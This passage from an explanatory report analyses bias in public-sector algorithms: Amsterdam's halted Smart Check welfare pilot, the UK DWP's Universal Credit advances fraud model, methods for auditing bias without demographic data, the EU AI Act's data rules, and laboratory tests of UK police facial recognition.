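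But such a result is not mathematically inevitable, because a better model can narrow every gap at once. Suppose better inputs let the first model find 30 more applications worth investigating per 1,000 Dutch applicants without any additional wrong flags. They also let it avoid 10 wrong flags per 1,000 non-Dutch applicants without missing anything it had found before. The base rates stay at 47.0% and 59.7%.

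| Measure | Original gap, in points | New gap, in points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flag rate | 18.5 | 14.5 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 15.5 |
| Recall | 14.8 | 8.4 |

Every gap shrinks, and no group is worse off. Helping one group also doesn't mathematically require harming another, although that happened with parents. Both kinds of trade-off are likely when an agency rearranges the same information, as reweighting does, but an agency that adds better inputs or corrects its labels may avoid them. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in calling both unavoidable.

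### The decision to stop

The officials who ran the pilot wanted to continue. Paul de Koning, who managed it, suggested another 12 months of testing and refinement, but he accepted that the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He later said that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The council agreed with his decision in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

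De Koning saw the trial as a scientific test in which stopping was always a possible outcome. This view has some merit, since the city measured bias before and during live use, compared the model with its staff, gave journalists its code and ended the project when the results were poor. The city also stopped after about three months of live screening, before the model had become part of the office's routine.

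Critics thought the city should never have started the project. The Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, first heard about Smart Check in late 2021. Its objections led the city to use fewer inputs and remove age, which the council considered a discriminatory indicator of possible fraud. In March 2022 it still called for the project to end, arguing that analysing everyone's personal data in this way was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It was also concerned about the lack of transparency and democratic control. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, complained that councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin, after years of work.

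De Zwart advised the city in November 2023 to abandon the model. He argued that it would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. In his view, better weights could not solve the problem, because the city was using other people's past behaviour to judge applicants. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

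The pilot's results support de Zwart's second argument more clearly than his first. The model was only as precise as caseworkers and flagged more applications, so it offered the city little benefit for the risk. The trial could not show whether a more accurate model would have been acceptable, because that is a question about values. Harry Bodaar, the city's welfare policy adviser, ruled out using AI to evaluate welfare applications again, though he attributed this partly to the city having started with one of the most complicated systems.

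### Back to the caseworkers

When Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, it went back to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the journalists that this was "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council was not surprised by the finding about caseworkers, because her group had always said that the existing system discriminated.

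Comparing only bias can be misleading, because the two processes flagged very different numbers of people. Caseworkers flagged 7% of beneficiaries, so they wrongly flagged at most 7%. In the test, the first model wrongly flagged 13.7% of Dutch applicants and 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants. These figures come from different populations, so the real difference may be smaller. Still, a process that is more biased in relative terms can harm fewer people in every group if it flags far fewer of them.

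Caseworkers' bias is also harder to correct than a model's, since developers can adjust a model's weights and rerun it on old applications. But the city could keep measuring caseworkers' bias with the kinds of data it used for its original test.

The City of Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, a 2024 draft letter to the council, describes the measures the city was relying on instead. A second employee checks every decision, staff can take a course on working without prejudice, and the office doesn't ask applicants about their religion or origins. The draft contains no figures on whether any of this reduces wrong investigations. It mentions the Smart Check analysis only in a note saying a reference to it might be added. The city also promised a separate report on human bias in its welfare process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

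## Audits of live benefit systems, and the data they lack

Amsterdam stopped its model after a few months of live use. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used its model for Universal Credit advances for about five years, and in July 2025 it published an assessment of how the model treats different groups. The assessment uses figures from real requests and decisions, which avoids the problem of judging a model on old files. But DWP had usable data on only one of the nine protected characteristics, and it published ratios between groups instead of the rates.

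### The two ratios

DWP analysed advances that the model had scored between 1 April 2024 and 31 March 2025. If a claimant had made several requests, it picked one at random. It then compared each group with the largest group of the same kind on two measures:

- The first ratio is the group's flag rate divided by the comparison group's flag rate.
- The second takes the share of flagged requests that an employee refused, and divides it in the same way. DWP counts a refusal as confirmation of fraud, so here a flag is "upheld" if an employee refused the advance.

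A ratio of 1 means no difference. DWP calls a difference "notable" if the ratio is below 0.80 or above 1.25.

| Group | Compared with | Ratio of flag rates | Ratio of upheld rates |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
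| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the 0.97 for non-UK nationals. The model flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, and staff upheld the flags at about the same rate for both groups.

The ratios also limit what the unpublished rates can be. No group's flag rate can exceed 100%, so if people aged 66 and over had 49.24 times the flag rate of people aged 35–44, the model flagged at most about 2% of the younger group. Similarly, staff can have upheld at most 82% of flags in the 35–44 group, because the rate for people aged 25–34 was 1.22 times as high. The upheld rate was then at most 48% for people aged 55–65 and 19% for those aged 66 and over. For couples, the limit is about 24%. Staff therefore went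 on to approve most of the flagged requests in these three groups.

The figure of 49.24 needs care because people aged 66 and over made up only 0.1% of the cases and are an unusual group, able to claim Universal Credit only through a partner or after moving from tax credits. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, a campaign group's summary of its own investigation, says that the model profiled around one million people in a year, and 0.1% of that would be about 1,000 people. The exact ratio may be unreliable, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. A model that learned from very few older claimants might treat their unusual circumstances as suspicious. This can't be checked from DWP's public record of the model, because the department withheld the entry on whether the training data were complete and representative.

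### Should the ratios move together?

DWP considers a result good when the two ratios are "consistent", which in practice means that both are above 1 or both are below it. It reasons that the model should flag a group more often if fraud is more common among that group's requests. By this test, the results were good for people under 35, couples and people who reported an illness, but the results for people over 44 and non-UK nationals needed further work.

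The second ratio doesn't measure how common fraud is in a group, because it covers only the requests that the model flagged. Suppose fraud is twice as common in one group as in another, and the model flags twice as many people there with the same accuracy. The first ratio would be 2 and the second would be 1. DWP would call them inconsistent, although the model had responded to the difference as intended.

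The test can also pass a model that works badly. The model flagged couples' requests at 0.83 times the rate for single claimants, but staff upheld those flags only 0.24 times as often, so a flag on a couple's request was more likely to delay a genuine one. Per request, the model found about a fifth as much fraud among couples (0.83 × 0.24 ≈ 0.20), although it flagged them almost as often. DWP called this consistent because both ratios were below 1.

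The test's warning is sensible for people aged 55–65, who received 2.8 times as many flags as people aged 35–44. Their flags were also much less likely to be right. A higher rate of fraud could explain the extra flags but not, by itself, their lower accuracy. DWP accepted that for these age groups the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect".

DWP also points out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances. Someone using a false identity might claim to be 60, so a higher rate of fraudulent requests in an age group doesn't mean that people of that age commit more fraud. This is a good reason not to blame the group, but it doesn't help real 60-year-olds, whose honest requests look like the false ones.

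### Why equal upheld rates don't prove equal treatment

Suppose Groups G and H each make 1,000 requests for an advance, and 50 requests in each group are fraudulent.

| | Group G | Group H |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fraudulent requests | 50 | 50 |
| Flagged requests | 40 | 90 |
| Flags upheld | 20 | 45 |
| Upheld rate | 50% | 50% |
| Genuine requests flagged | 20 of 950 (2.1%) | 45 of 950 (4.7%) |
| Fraudulent requests missed | 30 | 5 |

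The ratios are 2.25 for flags and 1 for the share of flags upheld, close to the actual figures for non-UK nationals. Yet fraud is equally common in both groups. The model has better information about fraud in Group H, so it finds more of it, but honest applicants in that group are also more than twice as likely to face a check.

The same ratios could come from a real difference in fraud. If Group H had about 112 fraudulent requests, the model would be finding 40% of the fraud in each group. Published figures on flags and upheld flags are not enough to tell these two cases apart. In both, an honest applicant in Group H is more likely to be flagged.

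Upheld rates can also be equal when an agency uses a lower threshold for flagging one group. Suppose it flags 40 people in Group G, each with a 55% chance of fraud, and ignores everyone in that group with a 30% chance. In Group H, it flags 30 people with an 80% chance and another 30 with a 30% chance. The expected upheld rate is 55% in both groups, even though the agency checks people in Group H at a level of risk it ignores in Group G.

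DWP's ratios do support one fairly firm conclusion about genuine requests. If p is the upheld rate for UK nationals, then the relative share of requests that the model flagged and staff approved is

2.27 × (1 − 0.97p) / (1 − p)

This ratio is at least 2.27 whatever p is, and about 2.34 at an upheld rate of 50%. So non-UK nationals were over twice as likely as UK nationals to have a request flagged and then approved by staff. For people aged 55–65, the ratio is at least 2.8, and about 4 if staff upheld half the flags in the comparison group. DWP could have published these comparisons using data it already had.

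Upheld rates still depend on staff making the right decisions. Suppose that only 36 of the 90 flagged requests in Group H are fraudulent, and staff refuse those plus 9 genuine ones because foreign documents are harder to verify. The upheld rate is still 50%, although the model's true precision is 40%. DWP trains the model on the outcomes of past requests, so mistaken refusals could also make it more likely to flag similar people.

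Blind review hides the risk rating from staff, so they cannot refuse a request merely because the model scored it highly. But they still see the information needed to make a decision, which may reveal the claimant's age or nationality. To check for bias at that stage, DWP could have a second employee review some refusals with those details removed where possible.

### What the random control sample could add

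DWP also sends staff a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk. It combines these "in equal proportions" with a random sample of high-risk requests, and reports that the model is 2.9 times more effective at finding fraud than this combined sample.

The phrase is ambiguous. If half the sampled requests were high-risk and DWP counted every case equally, the model could be at most twice as effective as the sample, even if staff found no fraud among the low-risk requests. The figure of 2.9 therefore suggests that DWP either sampled both kinds of request at the same rate or weighted the results to match the real mix.

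If the sample does represent all requests, it also gives an estimate of recall. Recall equals the flag rate times the model's precision, divided by the overall rate of fraud. Since precision is 2.9 times the overall rate,

recall = 2.9 × flag rate

The limits from the age table put the overall flag rate below 4%. The model's recall, meaning the share it flags of the requests that staff would refuse as fraudulent if they reviewed them all, would therefore be below about 12%. A model can be much better than random checks and still miss most of these requests.

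This sample is a strength of the system because it gives DWP some outcomes for unflagged requests. DWP could use them to compare recall and false positive rates across age groups, and perhaps between UK and non-UK nationals. The sample may be too small for precise comparisons, in which case DWP could publish the margins of error or sample more requests over several years.

### DWP's case for keeping the model

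DWP concluded that it had "minimal concerns" about discrimination and could reasonably keep the model running. It reasoned that a human makes every decision, the typical delay for a genuine request is a day, and checking the riskiest requests spares most claimants extra checks. A refusal does not end someone's Universal Credit claim, and the claimant can ask for another advance. DWP also promised to retrain the model to reduce the differences by age and nationality.

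Before it introduced the model and other data-driven controls, DWP required every claimant who wanted an advance to attend a face-to-face appointment. Returning to that system would make many more people wait. But DWP uses several fraud controls together, so it could instead drop only the model.

The model's direct savings are small. Schofield, DWP's most senior official, told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee in December 2025 that the model had directly saved less than £5.0 million over three years by identifying around 7,000 requests that staff then refused (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). That is about £700 per refusal, or at most £1.7 million a year. By comparison, the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts all Universal Credit overpayments at £6.7 billion in 2025–26.

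The department had earlier said the model contributed to a much larger fall in advances fraud. In 2020 auditors reported around 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims for advances over 18 months, worth £100–150 million. DWP's estimate for 2024–25 was between zero and £60 million. Schofield attributes most of this fall to the wider set of controls, and the two estimates also use different definitions of fraud. DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure advances fraud precisely, so it infers the total from its wider fraud statistics.

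Critics argue that such modest savings make the unequal treatment harder to justify. In *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026), Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, said the figures raised questions about whether the model was proportionate. The refusals amount to about 2,300 a year, less than 0.2% of the number of advances DWP paid in 2024–25. DWP didn't tell Trendall whether the savings had exceeded the cost of building and running the model. It replied that the model was three times better than random selection at identifying fraud risk and that people always made the final decision.

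Amnesty International went further in evidence to the committee, arguing that DWP may have created systems that nobody can test for discrimination, and then treated the lack of data as if it excused the department from its duty of equal treatment. The first claim is too strong for age, which DWP did test, but it applies well to race and sex. The second is a legal argument that the assessment does not settle.

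Some criticism fits the 2024–25 results less well. In *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*, the charity Public Law Project says that one automated system discriminated against older people, disabled people and certain nationalities. The later assessment supports the concern about older people and shows a large gap by nationality. But people who reported an illness received far fewer flags than others. Reported illness is not the same as disability in law, so this result neither supports nor rules out the claim of discrimination against disabled people.

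On balance, DWP's reasons justify checking risky requests in some way more clearly than they justify using this particular model. The harm to each wrongly flagged person is usually small, but so is the measured benefit. A trial that turned the model off for a random share of requests but kept the other controls would show how much additional fraud the model prevents.

### Retraining, reviews and a new model

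DWP published its record of the model in the government's register of algorithms in December 2025. Trendall counted 17 fields where the department had withheld information because, it said, the details could help fraudsters. That is a plausible reason to hide the exact inputs, but it's harder to see how a summary of which groups the training data cover would help someone commit fraud. Selman pointed out that people can challenge the refusal of a freedom of information request, but have no similar way to challenge a department that withholds details from the register.

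The Department for Work and Pensions (2026) sent the Public Accounts Committee an assessment of the model's effectiveness on 10 July, and the committee published the letter on 3 September. To show that retraining had worked, the department would need to give the two ratios for the retrained model, preferably with false positive rates from the control sample. In October an MP asked for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic, but the department's answer, published by UK Parliament, gave neither. It is therefore still unclear whether retraining has narrowed the gaps for older claimants and non-UK nationals.

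The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA) protects the rights of EU citizens who live in the UK under the Brexit agreements. According to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA closed an inquiry into the treatment of EU citizens on 6 August with no further action. DWP had shown it classified information, including during a site visit, which satisfied the IMA that the model does not use nationality "or similar" as a risk factor.

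That finding is useful but limited, because leaving out nationality doesn't prevent other inputs from acting as proxies for it, and the model still flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often. The IMA also concluded that EU citizens were not at increased risk of disadvantage. That could be true if the gap came mainly from non-EU nationals, but DWP has not published separate figures for EU citizens. The evidence is classified, so outsiders have to trust the IMA's judgement.

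DWP is now testing a model for a much larger programme. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that the model helps select existing claims for Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether a claimant is receiving the right amount. DWP says staff will make all the decisions. Researchers have warned that some claimants could be at a disadvantage, and the reviews can cause stress.

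*DWP to extend benefit error review regime* (PublicTechnology, 2025) reports that the review team had assessed more than a million claims and saved £1.35 billion by May 2025, and that DWP expected savings of £13.6 billion by 2030. Those savings come from the whole review programme, so they don't measure the new model's effect. Still, a model that improved the selection even slightly could save far more than the advances model has. A biased one could also affect many more people, and could affect their regular income instead of a single advance.

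DWP estimates fraud and error in Universal Credit by checking a statistical sample of claims, according to the National Audit Office. Because these checks include people whom no model selected, DWP could use them to estimate how many errors the new model misses in each group, which it could not do for advances.

Even those labels are disputable. DWP divides overpayments into fraud, claimant error and official error. It sometimes blames the claimant for misreporting income from another benefit even though DWP's own records show that income, a practice the National Audit Office disagrees with. A model trained to predict "claimant error" could learn to flag people for mistakes that the auditor attributes to the department. The auditor also reports that claimants across all benefits received £4.9 billion less than they were eligible for in 2025–26. A review model trained only on overpayments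 would not be trained to detect these shortfalls.

### Why DWP could test only age

Universal Credit claimants can choose whether to answer questions about ethnicity, religion and other protected characteristics. DWP analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of the people concerned gave an answer, and it doesn't count "prefer not to say" as one. Among requests that the model flagged, response rates were below 70% except for age, because claimants have to give their date of birth.

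The 70% rule is meant to prevent false conclusions when the people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose the model flags 1,000 people, 600 answer a question about ethnicity, and 120 of those belong to a minority group. The group makes up 20% of those who answered. But none or all of the other 400 might belong to it, so its true share of the people flagged could be anywhere between 12% and 52%.

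Missing answers still matter at a response rate of 70%. If 700 of 1,000 people answered and 140 of them belonged to the group, the group's true share could be anywhere from 14% to 44%. The 70% threshold is a convention, and a dataset just above it is hardly more informative than one just below it. DWP could publish such ranges for characteristics that miss the threshold. Some would be too wide to be useful, though a very large disparity might still show up.

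The department could also ask a random sample of flagged and unflagged claimants to answer the questions again, explaining that the answers would be used only to check for bias. A few thousand good answers may be more useful than a million incomplete records. The request would have to come from someone claimants trust, since people whose payments are under review may worry about how the department will use the information.

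The nationality results cannot replace data on race, because many British people belong to ethnic minorities. DWP itself warns against using them to draw conclusions about race. DWP also did not publish results for combined groups, such as non-UK nationals over 55. It says it could not study overlaps between protected characteristics because it had data on only one. But it had age and nationality for the same requests, so it could have checked whether one disparity partly explained the other.

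### Race data that American agencies can't link

In the United States, another government agency may have the information. The Census Bureau asks people about their race, but by law it cannot share individual answers with other agencies. The Privacy Act of 1974 also limits how agencies share personal records with one another, and the Paperwork Reduction Act requires them to seek approval before asking the public new questions.

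*The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2023) examines how federal agencies responded to President Biden's 2021 order to assess whether their programmes treated racial groups equitably. Many agencies lacked the data to do so, and privacy rules made it hard to obtain. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but any agency that wants to test a model for racial bias still needs to know, or estimate, the race of the people the model affects.

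The restrictions have a good purpose, because a government that can link everyone's race to their tax and benefit records can also use that link to target people. Linking the data inside a statistical office and releasing only totals reduces the danger, since the agency running the model never sees an individual's race. The linking still requires a legal basis, and totals for very small groups could reveal information about individuals.

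### Guessing which group people belong to

When agencies can't link records, researchers often estimate race from a person's name and address. The usual method starts with the racial mix of people who have a given surname, then adjusts it for where the person lives:

P(group | name, place) ∝ P(group | name) × P(place | group)

Suppose 60% of people with a surname are Black and 40% are White. One in 10,000 Black people lives in a certain neighbourhood, compared with three in 10,000 White people. The relative weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for Black and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for White, so someone with this surname in this neighbourhood has an estimated one-third chance of being Black.

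Elzayn, Smith and colleagues used this approach in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2025). The US tax authority does not record race, but they found that it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The range comes from two calculations, one that should understate the difference and one that should overstate it. Much of the gap arose because the tax authority focused on people who had claimed too much in tax credits instead of on the total amount of tax that people had underreported. The estimates were too uncertain to be very informative about any individual, but they were good enough to reveal a large disparity and suggest a remedy.

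Assigning each person to the most likely group and treating the guess as fact is riskier. Suppose two groups of 1,000 have true flag rates of 10% and 20%, and the method puts a random fifth of each group in the other one. The first inferred group would then include 80 flagged people who belong in it and 40 who belong in the second, a rate of 12%. The second would have a rate of 18%, so the apparent gap would be 6 percentage points instead of 10.

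An agency that used these guesses for debiasing could believe it had solved the problem. If it added or removed flags at random until both inferred groups had a rate of 15%, the actual groups' rates would be about 11.7% and 18.3%, a gap of 6.7 points that would not appear in the agency's own figures.

Errors in assigning people to groups are seldom random, so they can also make a gap in flag rates look too large. Methods that use names and addresses are more likely to correctly identify minority residents who live in segregated neighbourhoods. If an agency also flags people in those neighbourhoods more often, the minority residents these methods correctly identify will have a higher flag rate than their group as a whole. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) showed that assigning people to their most likely group can bias the measured disparity in either direction.

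Experiments on debiasing with uncertain group data have had mixed results. In *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (2021), Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson found that errors in inferred characteristics could undermine methods meant to rank people fairly. They advised against using inferred characteristics unless the inferences were very accurate. In *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (2023), Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson compared methods for yes-or-no predictions. They found that methods designed to tolerate errors in group data, or to work without it, could perform about as well as those that relied on it.

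The later result is encouraging, but an agency can't verify that such a method worked for a real group without reliable data on some of that group's members. A small sample of people who state their own ethnicity would be a better test than a large file of guessed ethnicities. Changing one person's treatment because of their surname would also be much harder to defend, both to that person and to a court, than estimating a disparity across a million people.

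### Searching for disadvantaged clusters

Another approach is to look for groups that a system treats differently without choosing the groups in advance. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a risk profile that the Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, used between 2012 and 2023 to find students who falsely claimed to live away from their parents. Students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant.

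The profile was a set of rules, not a model trained on past cases. The rules tended to give higher scores to students who were in vocational education, were younger or lived near their parents. A high score could lead to an investigation, which might include a home visit.

None of these rules uses ethnicity, but each can act as a proxy for it. For example, students from families with a migration background may be more likely to attend vocational college or to rent a room in the same city as their parents. The files DUO used for the profile had no data on migration background, so it could not see the effect directly.

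The researchers' tool starts with all the students in one cluster and a measure of how the system treated each of them, such as whether they received a high risk score. It then splits the students into clusters with similar characteristics, concentrating on clusters where treatment varies most. It keeps splits that reveal a group that was treated noticeably worse. People who know the system then examine the worst-treated clusters and judge whether the difference could amount to discrimination.

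The audit covered more than 250,000 students. The clusters it identified pointed to a disparity between students with a non-European migration background and those of Dutch origin. DUO was a good test case because other evidence had already established that disparity, including totals from the national statistics office, which could link students to their origins. The tool picked up a relevant pattern, but it didn't by itself reveal that migration background was involved.

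That last step would be difficult in an agency without outside statistics. A cluster might consist of 19-year-olds at vocational colleges who live 2 kilometres from their parents. The auditors would still have to know, or find out, which communities these students came from. Some clusters would also be unsurprising, because a profile that gives points for living close to one's parents necessarily scores such students higher. The tool can't determine whether that rule is justified.

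Searching through many clusters also produces false alarms. If an auditor runs independent tests on 20 clusters that the system treats identically, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one cluster will look unfairly treated. Using the same students to find the clusters and to test them makes this worse, because the search tends to pick out differences that arose by chance. In simulations, Holstege and colleagues found that the tool could report bias where none existed. They recommend using one part of the data to find the clusters and another to test them, with a stricter significance threshold when there are several tests.

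The method can also miss real bias. If a system treats an ethnic group unfairly but the group's members are spread evenly across all types of education, ages and distances, no cluster will stand out. The method is therefore most useful when proxies cause the disparity, as they often do in profiles and predictive models. It is less useful for finding bias in decisions staff make after seeing a name or a face.

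The Dutch government apologised in 2024 for indirect discrimination and set aside €61 million to compensate more than 10,000 students. It could identify the harm because someone had linked the students' files to data on their origins, years after the first home visits. DWP might be able to arrange a similar check for ethnicity using Britain's census. The statistics office would hold the linked records and return only totals.

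### What EU law requires and permits

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses both unrepresentative data and missing sensitive data. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to evaluate whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits. The UK is no longer bound by EU law, so the Act does not govern DWP's use of its model in Britain.

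Article 10 requires the training, validation and test data for a high-risk system to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for their intended purpose. The data's statistical properties must suit the people on whom the agency will use the system, and developers must account for the place and setting where it will operate. Developers must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination or harm people's health, safety or rights, and take suitable steps to prevent and reduce them.

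The article sets no minimum share for any group. This is sensible, because no single share would suit every task, but it leaves much to developers' judgement. Representative files can still contain biased labels, so the duty to look for bias matters as much as the duty to obtain representative data.

EU data protection law sets stricter rules for "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. The AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary. They must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access and reuse, protect people's identities, keep the data from other parties, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. They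 must also record why they needed the data.

Developers don't need this exception to test for differences by age, sex or nationality, because these are not special categories. Ordinary data protection rules still apply.

In May 2026, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed to amend the Act. The agreement delays the rules for high-risk uses such as benefits from August 2026 to December 2027. It also allows others besides the developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data for bias checks, still only when strictly necessary. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make systems that were already in use comply.

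The exception removes a legal obstacle for agencies that hold sensitive data or can obtain it. It does not oblige claimants to state their ethnicity or other public bodies to share their data. An agency whose claimants leave the equality questions blank would still need another way to measure bias. The ban on passing the data to other parties may also complicate an independent audit, unless the auditors work inside the agency or receive only totals.

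## Laboratory tests of police facial recognition

DWP could test its model for bias by age but not by race, because too few claimants had stated their ethnicity. Laboratory testers of facial recognition avoid this problem by recruiting volunteers who state their ethnicity. One test found a large racial gap in the algorithm that UK police use to search custody photographs. Police chiefs chose a setting that greatly reduced the gap, but abandoned it a month later because forces were getting fewer leads.

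### How a search can pick the wrong person

An officer starts with a photograph of an unknown person, such as a still from a shop's security camera. The software compares the face with every photograph in a database, gives each comparison a similarity score and lists the closest matches. POST, the UK Parliament's research office, explains that an operator then checks the matches and passes them to investigating officers. British police forces use the Police National Database, which holds photographs taken of people in custody.

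The person on camera may never have been in custody. The database then contains no correct match, but someone's photograph is still the closest. A match threshold hides every candidate whose score is too low. A false positive identification occurs when a search for someone who is not in the database still returns a candidate above the threshold. This usually harms the wrongly matched candidate, who may become a suspect, rather than the person on camera.

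A higher threshold hides more of these wrong candidates but also some correct ones, especially when the photograph is blurred or shows the face at an angle.

### The test of the police algorithm

*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by Britain's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), reports a test of the Cognitec algorithm that searches the Police National Database. NPL used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, including custody-style portraits, phone pictures and selfies. The testers mixed the volunteers' portraits with about 180,000 real custody photographs, roughly 30,000 for each combination of sex and ethnic group (Asian, Black or white).

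The testers ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose portraits were in the database. With no threshold, the right person came first in all but three. In another 3,914 searches, they left out the volunteer's own portrait, so any candidate above the threshold was wrong. The last five columns of the table show how often these searches returned a wrong candidate for each group of volunteers.

| Threshold | Correct person found | White | Asian | Black | Black men | Black women |
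|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for Black people was 5.5% overall, but it was much higher for women than for men. Black women's rate was almost 100 times white women's rate of 0.1%. That ratio is uncertain because the margin of error for white women is larger than the rate itself, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 10 percentage points. At a threshold of 0.70, the gap grew to 57 points, although the ratio fell below 5.

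At a threshold of 0.85, the remaining differences between groups were too small for the National Physical Laboratory to test for statistical significance. At 0.90, the algorithm produced no false positives but missed 17% of the Black men who were in the database, compared with about 10% of white men and 1% of Asian men. A missed match may leave a crime unsolved, but it doesn't put the wrong person under suspicion. None of these thresholds gave every group the same rates of both false positives and missed matches.

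### Why police chiefs reversed the higher threshold

NPL's draft findings date from March 2024, according to *Police*, a written answer from the policing minister (Jones, 2026). Wilding and Boffey used internal documents to report what happened next in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates forces, ordered a higher threshold, which significantly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a potential match also fell, from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that searches now "returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed its order the following month.

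In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removes more than 90% of false positives and loses fewer than 2 in 100 correct matches. When police raised their threshold, three-quarters of the searches that used to produce a candidate no longer did. Both results could be right. The volunteers' photographs were generally good, whereas a poor photograph can lower the correct person's score as well. The forces may also have switched between thresholds other than 0.80 and 0.85. The Home Office and the council refused to tell the journalists which threshold police were using.

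The forces' figures also count every search that returned somebody, whether or not it was the right person. If nearly all the candidates that the higher threshold would hide were wrong, raising it would have saved officers work, but if a third were right, it would have seriously harmed victims of crime. Forces could have estimated the share who were right by checking a sample of old searches.

This remedy required only a change of setting, without new data or retraining. But it burdened the forces, which could lobby the council, to benefit people in the database, who had no such influence. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, might have represented them, but it learned of the bias only shortly before the government published the test in December 2025. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025)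 calls this "disappointing", given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

Police forces sometimes put other concerns ahead of usefulness. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) says that Essex Police paused its use of live facial recognition, which scans passers-by, after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks.

The low threshold may still be in use. *Biometrics* (Hanson, 2026), a written answer from a Home Office minister, says that at police settings the algorithm found 99% of the people who were in the database. This matches NPL's result at 0.80, but the figure isn't precise enough to identify the setting. *Facial recognition technology* (CaraComp, 2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, cites police inspectors' figures showing that 74% of the 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026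 returned a possible match. That is far above the 14% under the higher threshold, although the two percentages may not cover the same kinds of search.

### The replacement and "no significant bias"

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia for a planned national face-matching service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it on the same volunteers. Correct matches scored at least 3,981 on this algorithm's own scale, and wrong ones scored at most 3,051. With any threshold between these scores, the algorithm found every volunteer who was in the database and returned no matches for those who were not.

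This improvement removed the trade-off between wrong and missed matches on these photographs. The Home Office told Wilding and Boffey that the algorithm had "no statistically significant bias". Hanson said, more carefully, that it "can be used at settings" with no such bias.

Outside that range, results differed between demographic groups. At a threshold of 7,727, the algorithm found 97.4% of Asian, 95.2% of white and 92.5% of Black volunteers who were in the database, and the rate for Asian volunteers was significantly higher than for the others. At a threshold of 2,010, it wrongly returned a match in 9.1% of searches for Black women, 3.6% for Black men and 3.2% for white women, but NPL did not find these differences significant.

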